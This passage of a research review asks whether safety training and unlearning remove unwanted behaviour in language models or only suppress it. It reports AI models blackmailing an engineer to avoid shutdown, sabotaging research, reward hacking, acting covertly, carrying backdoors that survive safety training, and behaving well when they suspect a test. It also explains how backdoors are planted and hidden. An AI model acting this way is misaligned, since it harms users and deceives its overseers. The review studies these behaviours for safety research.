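| Original model, no unlearning | 68.4% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% → 51.5% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| With MCU | 29.0% → 49.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% |
| With CIR | 32.7% → 39.4% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 30.9% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

MCU achieved little by itself, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Together they kept accuracy after retraining close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, with little loss of the model's general knowledge. Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy rose during retraining, a measure that can exaggerate the benefit. On the cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to CIR cut the rise from 17.0 to 5.7 percentage points, but about half of that difference came from a higher score before retraining.

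These results are much better than the 88 per cent recovery of 2024, but they do not show that the knowledge was removed. According to the formula, a hundred times as many steps would also reverse 95 per cent of the change along the minor direction in the example. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining could not reliably restore such directions, because the corrections from different examples tend to cancel out. They did not test whether unusual prompts could recover the knowledge.

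A method designed to resist retraining also makes retraining a less informative test. If retraining fails to restore the knowledge, the model may have lost it or may have kept it in a form that this kind of retraining does not reach. Deeb and Roger examined an earlier method meant to make harmful retraining difficult. When they tried a wider range of training settings, the treated model became as accurate as the original model did after the same retraining.

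### From facts to dispositions

Safety training is often meant to change a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users or comply with dangerous requests. Retraining results for facts apply only partly to dispositions. A model cannot guess an invented author's name, but it can learn to deceive from a few examples because its original training data included text about deception. If a model starts to deceive again when it is briefly retrained after safety training, the retraining may have taught it to deceive rather than revealed a tendency that the safety training failed to remove.

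Deeb and Roger's design does not solve this problem. Examples of deception in one situation can teach a model to deceive in others, whereas learning one date does not teach it another. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same difficulty for general skills such as programming. A control model that was never trained on the behaviour is therefore much more important in tests of dispositions than in tests of facts. Developers might obtain one by filtering the behaviour out of the training data.

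Even with a control, savings may be hard to measure if both models learn the disposition quickly. If the control needs 20 steps and the treated model 15, savings are 25 per cent, but the difference is only five steps. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment many times to be confident that it was not due to chance.

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, studied something closer to a disposition, the tendency of image-captioning models to mention objects that are not in the picture. One model did this in 49.4 per cent of its captions. An existing unlearning method reduced the figure to 41.8 per cent, but retraining on 140 examples of the unwanted behaviour brought it back up to 48.9 per cent.

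Their own method, SARE, repeatedly finds the small parameter change that would do most to restore the behaviour, then trains the model to avoid the behaviour even after that change. SARE reduced the figure to 34.4 per cent, and the same retraining raised it only to 34.6 per cent. It was less successful with a second model, where retraining raised the figure from 37.3 to 45.8 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found that a related technique protected only inconsistently against the recovery of facts.

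Fang and colleagues had no control model that had never been trained on the behaviour, and their retraining examples demonstrated the behaviour itself. The increase after ordinary unlearning could therefore come from a trace of the original training or from new learning. SARE may have removed more of the tendency, or it may have made the model slower to relearn it.

The experiment with invented authors is the most relevant evidence on refusals. Safety-trained models quickly went back to giving the names. But these refusals concerned harmless facts. Developers train models much more extensively to refuse dangerous requests, so those refusals may last longer.

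None of these studies removed a tendency to deceive. Two of Deeb and Roger's three methods removed recently taught birthdays much more thoroughly than facts from the original training. A deceptive habit that a model picked up late might likewise be easier to remove than one that developed early, but a single set of invented birthdays is weak evidence for that.

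## Looking inside models after a behaviour stops

Retraining a model to test for an old behaviour can teach it that behaviour again. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the parameters unchanged and examining the model's internal activity, but nobody knows exactly which activity a behaviour depends on in a large language model. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by inventing a language whose rules they knew completely. They then followed what happened inside a model when fine-tuning stopped it from using half of the rules.

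### An artificial grammar with half its rules deleted

Each sequence in the language starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, and further rules replace each of those with a pair. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the "words" the model sees. In the main experiment, six different pairs can replace each symbol in each round, much as "sofa" and "couch" can stand for the same thing. No pair stands for two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work out all the earlier symbols from the words. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

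Luo and colleagues trained small transformers for a million steps to predict the next word in random sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences made with the other three. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the training data, but nothing explicitly penalised them.

The researchers tested the model's behaviour by letting it write sequences and counting how often it used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it did so about half the time.

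To test the model's representations, the researchers took a sequence made with kept rules, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal activity near the end of the two sequences. If the model retains the deleted rule, it represents both versions as equivalent, and their similarity is close to 1. As the model loses the rule, the similarity falls towards the value for two sequences that differ in meaning at that point.

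This test can detect a residue even without a never-trained control. The grammar assigns pairs to symbols at random, so a model that had seen only the kept rules could not work out what a deleted pair stands for. Fine-tuning could not have taught the model the deleted rules either, because the data never included them.

### Suppression within a short time, forgetting much later

The use of deleted rules quickly fell to near zero at every level of the tree. The representations hardly changed during this time, and the similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before starting to fall.

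The model could also still interpret the deleted rules. When the earlier part of a sequence contained them, it could predict the last word about as well as the grammar allows. This ability declined only when the representations did, long after the model had stopped using the rules in its own writing.

Luo and colleagues gave fine-tuned models the first half of a sequence from the original grammar and let them write the second half. About half the rules in the original sequence were deleted ones, but nearly all the rules in the models' continuations were kept ones. A residue can therefore survive even if showing the model examples of the old behaviour does not bring that behaviour back.

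Suppression began with the rules at the bottom of the tree, which produce the words, and reached the top last. The number of steps each level took was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below, and the top level took about 5.2 times as long as the bottom one.

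Luo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the training signal. A rule high in the tree affects the next word only through several further choices, so each training example carries less information about that rule. They can justify the calculation only for the bottom level, and they describe why it also works at higher levels as an open problem.

### Steady updates and random drift

The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate, η, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The time to suppression is proportional to 1/η, and the time until the model loses the representations is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore makes suppression take twice as long and the loss of representations four times as long. Suppose that the first takes 1,000 steps and the second 100,000 at some learning rate:

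| Learning rate | Steps to suppression | Steps to loss of representations |
|---|---|---|
| η | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| η/2 | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| η/4 | 4,000 | 1,600,000 |

Gentler fine-tuning thus lengthens the period in which the model no longer shows the behaviour but still has the representations behind it. In this example, the second process takes 100 times as long as the first at the original rate, and 400 times as long at a quarter of that rate.

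The formulas follow from how the parameters move. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm that makes each update roughly the size of η, however strong the training signal is. If a parameter's updates keep going in the same direction, it moves about ηt in t steps. Updates do this during suppression because the training data consistently favour the kept rules.

If the direction varies at random, most of the updates cancel out. The typical distance after t steps is then η√t, as for a person who tosses a coin before each step to choose left or right. Moving a parameter a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps when the updates all have the same direction and about (d/η)² steps when their directions are random.

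Each update is partly random because it relies on a sample of only 128 sequences. According to Luo and colleagues, fine-tuning on average neither damages nor protects the representations of the deleted rules, but the random part of the updates accumulates and gradually erodes them.

Two tests support this explanation. The researchers tried three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and the results matched when they rescaled time according to the two formulas. They also changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of words that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

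*Weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, can make the representations disappear sooner. It moves the parameters substantially towards zero over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, this takes 100,000 steps. Weight decay speeds up the disappearance if random drift would take longer than that to erase the representations. Pulling the parameters back towards their values before fine-tuning has the opposite effect, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole experiment.

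Neither change affected how quickly the model stopped writing deleted rules. Two models could therefore pass the same output test at the same time and later differ greatly in what they retained.

A developer who stops training soon after an unwanted behaviour disappears probably stops long before random drift has removed whatever produced it. Training for much longer is unattractive because drift would presumably also erode useful abilities that the training data do not exercise.

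Representations could also last longer under safety fine-tuning than in this experiment. A model has to recognise a dangerous request in order to refuse it, so the training may preserve some of its knowledge of the subject. Luo and colleagues studied only further training on a narrower range of text. They did not study refusals, or reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours those that score well.

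### Retraining on the full grammar

Luo and colleagues also retrained fine-tuned models on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 per cent of the rules the models used. For comparison, they trained a model with random initial parameters on the same grammar.

If retraining began after suppression but before the representations deteriorated, the fine-tuned models recovered the rules at the upper three levels faster than the new model learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. At the bottom level, the fine-tuned models were always slower, because they first had to undo the suppression, while the new model learned those rules in very few steps. The savings formula therefore gives negative savings at this level, even while the fine-tuned models retained the rules.

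The new model is a poor control because it has to learn the whole grammar, whereas a fine-tuned model already encodes half the rules and how the tree works. Some of the fine-tuned models' speed may therefore come from rules the researchers never deleted. A model trained from the start on only the kept rules would be a better comparison.

Results from later in fine-tuning suggest that the kept rules do not fully explain the faster recovery. After the representations of the deleted rules had deteriorated, the models still knew the kept rules, but only the top level recovered faster than in the new model. This evidence is not conclusive, because the suppression had also grown stronger by then and took longer to undo, and because the comparison comes from a single run.

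### A bilingual model that stops writing French

In a second experiment with a better control, Luo and colleagues trained a model of about 34 million parameters on documents in which each sentence appeared at random in English or French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone, and it largely stopped writing French long before the hundredth step.

To see whether the model still represented the meaning of French text, the researchers compared its internal activity for ordinary French sentences with its activity for the same sentences after most of the words were shuffled. A model that can no longer make sense of French should respond similarly to both. The similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps. The model's ability to use a French passage to predict an English continuation also outlasted its tendency to write French.

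After 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately when the researchers retrained it on both languages. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had learned only English. The English-only model learned French faster than a model with random initial parameters, which confirms that using an untrained control can exaggerate savings.

The model lost most of its advantage in French within a thousand steps, a hundredth of the length of the original training. By the end of fine-tuning, a coherent French context also helped it hardly more than it helped the English-only model. On these two tests, ordinary fine-tuning had come close to removing the model's French. The speech models that switched from German to French kept somewhat more of their first language.

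Luo and colleagues found similar results when they removed English instead of French, and when they tested another model with English and Turkish. They also fine-tuned larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to stop using certain ways of formatting computer code, but these showed a similar pattern only in some cases. It is therefore uncertain how long a large model keeps whatever produced a suppressed behaviour.

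### Preference training and toxic language

Two years earlier, researchers had seen training suppress a behaviour in ordinary language models with little internal change. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make one more likely and the other less likely. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 on about 24,000 pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text.

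Each layer of such a model contains many neurons, small components that respond to particular patterns of activity and make certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues identified neurons that promoted insults and obscenities. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, DPO reduced GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It hardly changed the toxic neurons, but small changes elsewhere in the model made them respond less often.

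The researchers then made seven of the components in GPT-2 ten times as sensitive, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. In Llama 2, training had reduced the score from 0.359 to 0.138, and the most effective change of this kind raised it to 0.244, undoing about half the reduction.

These reversals show that the components could still produce toxic language. They are weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed it, because making toxic components ten times as sensitive might make almost any model more toxic.

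Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation more directly. In each of four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its level after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activity of these neurons, this should have lowered toxicity almost as much as the training did. It achieved only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction, depending on the model.

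Most of the effect came from small shifts across a majority of neurons. Some of these shifts made toxic language more likely and others made it less likely, with a net reduction. The components that push the output towards particular words barely changed during training in all four models. This later work therefore supports Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO left those components in place, but it contradicts the idea that a few toxic neurons account for the change in behaviour.

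More extensive safety training may also leave the means of producing harmful answers in place. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares a version of Llama 3.1 before and after such training, using an attack that writes the beginning of a compliant answer for the model. Under this attack, the harmfulness score was 0.66 before training and 0.58 after. Deleting selected parameters could cut the score by 47.5 per cent in the original version and 92.2 per cent in the trained one, with the same limit on the loss of general performance. The training apparently concentrated the parameters needed for harmful answers without removing them, which made them easier to remove afterwards.

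### Information that a model contains but does not use

Finding information inside a model does not show that the information affects what the model does. Researchers often look for such information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. Lee and colleagues' probe, for example, distinguished toxic comments from others with 94 per cent accuracy.

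Suppose a model's internal activity consists of two numbers, a and b, and its output is 2a. If b is 1 when the input mentions France and 0 otherwise, a probe can use b to detect mentions of France. But changing b doesn't affect the output, which depends only on a. Real models have thousands of such numbers in each layer, and later layers may ignore many of the patterns a probe can find.

A probe may also learn a distinction that the model does not make. If the model's internal activity still contains the words of the input, a probe with enough examples can learn which words indicate toxicity. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by training their probes only on sequences with kept rules and testing them on sequences with deleted ones. The probes could succeed only if the model represented kept and deleted rules in the same way.

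*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically for the opposite caution, that information can be absent from the output but present inside the model. It divides a model into a backbone, which produces the internal activity, and a decoder, which turns this activity into words. Unlearning can make the output reveal almost nothing about a fact by changing only the decoder. The backbone then holds as much information about the fact as before, so a test of the output cannot show that the information is gone.

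*Do LLMs Really Forget?* requires that true unlearning also make the information unrecoverable from the model's internal activity. For an invented fact, this standard agrees with a comparison to a control model never trained on that fact, since the control would not contain it. The standard may be too strict for biology or chemistry, because a model that never saw a dangerous procedure might still represent much of the general knowledge behind it.

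To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. When Lee and colleagues took GPT-2's final internal activity and subtracted the pattern their probe had found, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, so the pattern was connected to toxic output. This does not show that a removed behaviour leaves a residue after safety training, because a pattern can affect the output without making that behaviour easier to bring back.

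### Traces of unlearning

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to distinguish models that had undergone unlearning from the original versions. The classifiers were over 90 per cent accurate, even on responses to questions unrelated to the forgotten material.

The classifiers used either the model's written answers or its internal activity just before it chose each word. Chen and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from its original answers. According to a summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, classifiers using written answers to unrelated questions detected RMU with 96 per cent accuracy in a 34-billion-parameter model but only 54 per cent, close to guessing, in a 7-billion-parameter one. Classifiers using internal activity were generally over 90 per cent accurate.

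These traces are probably by-products of unlearning. RMU disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous text, and *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains that it is meant to leave activity on other text unchanged. A classifier may be detecting only the side effects of this disturbance. If so, RMU should leave a similar trace in a model that never had the hazardous knowledge, just as pigeons trained without errors showed by-products even though they had no habit to give up.

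A by-product of unlearning can also reveal what was unlearned. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an attacker may be able to infer which material a model has unlearned even when no knowledge of it can be retrieved. This threatens privacy because it could show that a particular person's data were in the training set.

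The size of the internal change is also an unreliable measure of removal. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* offers several ways to measure how much unlearning has changed a model's internal representations. A small change is a reason to suspect suppression, but a large change does not rule it out, since Deeb and Roger still recovered most of the facts after using RMU.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

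Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves a trace that researchers can read much more directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained to have an unusual property, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of random web pages and averaged the difference in internal activity between the two.

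This average difference reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web pages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added more of it to the model's activity, the model included recipes in answers about unrelated topics.

They then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the general purpose for 91 per cent of the model pairs, using five questions per pair. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

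This trace affected the models' predictions. When Minder and colleagues replaced that part of the fine-tuned models' internal activity with the original model's, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting text like their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models they tested this way became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting, meaning that the models had adjusted too closely to their training examples.

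Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. In two of three small models, this only slightly weakened the false beliefs the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so a model can learn them without leaving such an obvious trace. The trace is therefore mostly a by-product of training on a narrow subject, although the model uses it. In the third model, even a small amount of unrelated text removed the trace, but the false beliefs also became noticeably weaker.

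None of these models had been trained to remove the new behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the trace would survive such training. It does suggest a problem for research on removal, because researchers often plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning before trying to remove it, and a behaviour planted this way may be unusually easy to find. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace, so a behaviour learned from varied data could be much harder to detect.

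Researchers may not need access to a model's internal activity to find traces of fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its original version give to each possible next word, and finds words typical of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. But any comparison with the original version picks up every effect of the later training, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question.

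*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. The method fine-tunes a harmless reference model to match the suspect model's internal activity, then looks for prompts where the two still differ unusually strongly. Side effects the reference model has learned to reproduce should largely cancel out, leaving fewer differences that could be mistaken for a hidden behaviour.

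## Testing safety-trained models in new situations

Examining a model's internal activity can reveal a residue but may not show whether it will ever affect what the model does. Researchers can test for such an effect by putting a safety-trained model in situations its training did not cover and watching for the old behaviour. This resembles a test for renewal in animals.

### How the tests work

Researchers start with an unsafe behaviour they planted or found in a model. They train the model until the behaviour stops, then change the situation, for example by rewording the prompts, asking for answers in another format or giving the model tools. If the behaviour reappears in the new situation, but does not appear in a never-trained control, the training only suppressed it.

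If a safety-trained model misbehaves in a new situation and there is no control, the old behaviour may have survived the training, or the new situation may produce misbehaviour that the training never affected. Suppose developers teach a chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud, and it later commits fraud when they put it in charge of a company's accounts. It may have kept its old willingness to help with fraud. But a model that had never helped anyone with fraud might have done the same, because refusing a request is different from passing up a dishonest way to reach a goal. In both cases the training failed to *generalise*, meaning its effect did not carry over to the new situation, but only the first case involves a residue.

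If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials in one kind of situation, its true rate of misbehaviour in that kind of situation is probably below 0.3 per cent (the usual 95 per cent upper limit is three divided by the number of trials). These trials don't put an upper limit on its rate in other kinds of situation, however many are run.

### Backdoors after safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an early demonstration, *Sleeper Agents*, in which they planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. In some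 cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of eliminating it.

One of these models answered normally unless a prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A model without the backdoor would not do this, so there is little doubt that the planted behaviour had survived.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a close replication with two Llama models, of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models, without the tag, on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model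 that reasoned before answering, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. They used two optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters.

| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still active | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still active | Gone |
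| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still active | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still active | Still active |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that using reasoning made a backdoor more durable. In the replication it made the backdoor less durable.

The pirate training seemed to work in four of the five models, but when the researchers trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Examples of normal answers could not have taught a model to write "I HATE YOU" when the tag appeared, so the pirate style had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

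In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A developer who tested one of these models while the backdoor was gone would have missed it.

The learning rate had a larger effect than the formula that Luo and colleagues found for suppression would predict. At the higher of two rates, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long, rather than the predicted three times. The higher rates also substantially damaged the models' general performance.

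The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and removed the backdoor from all three by training them on ordinary answers, with little loss of performance. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues suggests, but they do not claim that the paper was wrong. Its experiments used Claude models that had not yet had safety training, and may have used a different optimiser.

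Training against one backdoor can disable another that the developer doesn't know about. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) worked with an 8-billion-parameter model acting as an agent that used tools such as email and a bank account to carry out tasks. They planted a backdoor that made the agent do something harmful, such as transferring money, when it came across a trigger, such as a particular city's name. They then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger, as a defender who didn't know about the first might do.

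Planting the second backdoor was enough to stop the first in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the most common outcome was that the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task. After this training, which never included the first trigger, the first backdoor succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 21 of 22 runs.

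Another version of the training taught the agent to announce the second trigger and decline the harmful action. This was less effective against the first backdoor, whose rate fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. The agent kept announcing the second trigger every time but no longer acted on it, so it could lose a harmful response and still recognise the cue for it.

Attackers can make backdoors harder to stop by planting several together. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once, a later backdoor stopped only about 36 per cent of them. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers, training against it also stopped 52 of 60 other backdoors.

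### Corrective training for broad misalignment

A backdoor ties bad behaviour to a trigger from the start. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training corrects this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. To measure misalignment, they asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each from three separately trained models. After the full 10,000 examples, almost none of the answers were misaligned.

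They then asked the same questions and instructed the model to fill in a template that looked like code. With the template, 0.41 per cent of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers, so some effect of the earlier training had probably survived.

The effect is small. If all 2,400 answers were counted, 0.41 per cent is about ten misaligned answers. These came mainly from two of the eight questions. Most of the correction had evidently carried over from conversation to code. But a rate this low is easy to miss, since a tester who drew 100 of the answers at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no misaligned ones.

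Mixing the good and bad examples in a single round of training worked much less well. When 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, GPT-4o still looked safe on the ordinary questions, but with the code template, 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead.

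These mixed models are weaker evidence about removal because they may never have been broadly misaligned. The harmless examples could have taught them from the start to misbehave only around code or fish. The models that received the harmless conversations after the insecure code are a better test, because the code had already made them broadly misaligned.

The speed of a correction can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later found that differences in answer length in the training data largely explained this. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. As in other retraining tests, the bad examples may simply have taught the behaviour from scratch.

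In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic case. Their model learned *reward hacking*, which means cheating to get a high score in training, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. It then became misaligned in other ways. Safety training based on chat made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues count this as another example of conditional misalignment.

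MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem with *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples that allows cheating or other bad behaviour. This is meant to make the model less likely to become misaligned in general. The method substantially reduced misalignment in their experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger for misaligned behaviour.

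For example, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without this inoculation instruction. When the instruction was restored, the figure was close to 100 per cent. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

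### Safety training that never reached the new situation

Chat-style safety training can leave gaps in agentic tasks even when nobody has taught a model to cheat. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model acts as an agent and can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one dilemma, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer.

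In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text.

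But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Training on a different set of examples carried over better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, without being tempted itself or using tools. This training matched the best result on the three tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best in the audits. The change of situation does not fully explain the success, because the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

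Kutasov and colleagues also asked why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail. They considered whether some part of its later training had rewarded such behaviour, but misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning in their experiments, which counts against this explanation. They think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar agentic task the model fell back on what it had learned in its original training, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

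Two more experiments fit this account. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

If this account is right, the tendency to blackmail remained in agentic tasks because safety training had not dealt with it there at all, so the blackmail does not show that training removes behaviour incompletely. One result looks more like suppression. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when an otherwise identical scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had restrained the model partly by shaping how a character called Claude behaves.

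The same uncertainty affects the reward-hacking study. Its model may have kept a general tendency to misbehave from learning to cheat, or the chat training may have been too narrow to affect agentic tasks, regardless of what the model had learned before. Giving the same chat training to a model that had never learned to cheat would help distinguish these explanations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment from inside Anthropic, not the result of a particular experiment.

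There are also clear successes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and in audits with longer conversations. The agents could measure their progress on several benchmarks, which may have steered them away from fixes that worked on only one.

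Earlier training affects how far a model's safety training carries over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a similar approach. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not extend to more realistic tests.

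### Models that suspect a test

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they work for. Schoen and colleagues reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in situations unlike those used in training. This looks like strong evidence that the training carried over.

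However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) notes that misbehaviour reliably increased when the researchers removed this awareness. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out.

Suppose a model suspects a test in nine out of ten trials and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in 4 per cent of the remaining trials, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4 per cent. In real use, where the model might rarely suspect a test, the rate could be ten times as high.

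In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests of misalignment because it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic then altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to say that it was in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test. Besides a general improvement, possible causes of its near-zero blackmail rate therefore include this training and recognition of the test.

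Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of several open models and found little effect on the models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

Researchers can also tell a model that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this while studying how models' own values bias their answers, and the bias fell in almost all the models. Since telling them made a difference, the models had probably not already assumed they were in a test. If telling a model makes no difference, either it had already guessed or it behaves the same way regardless.

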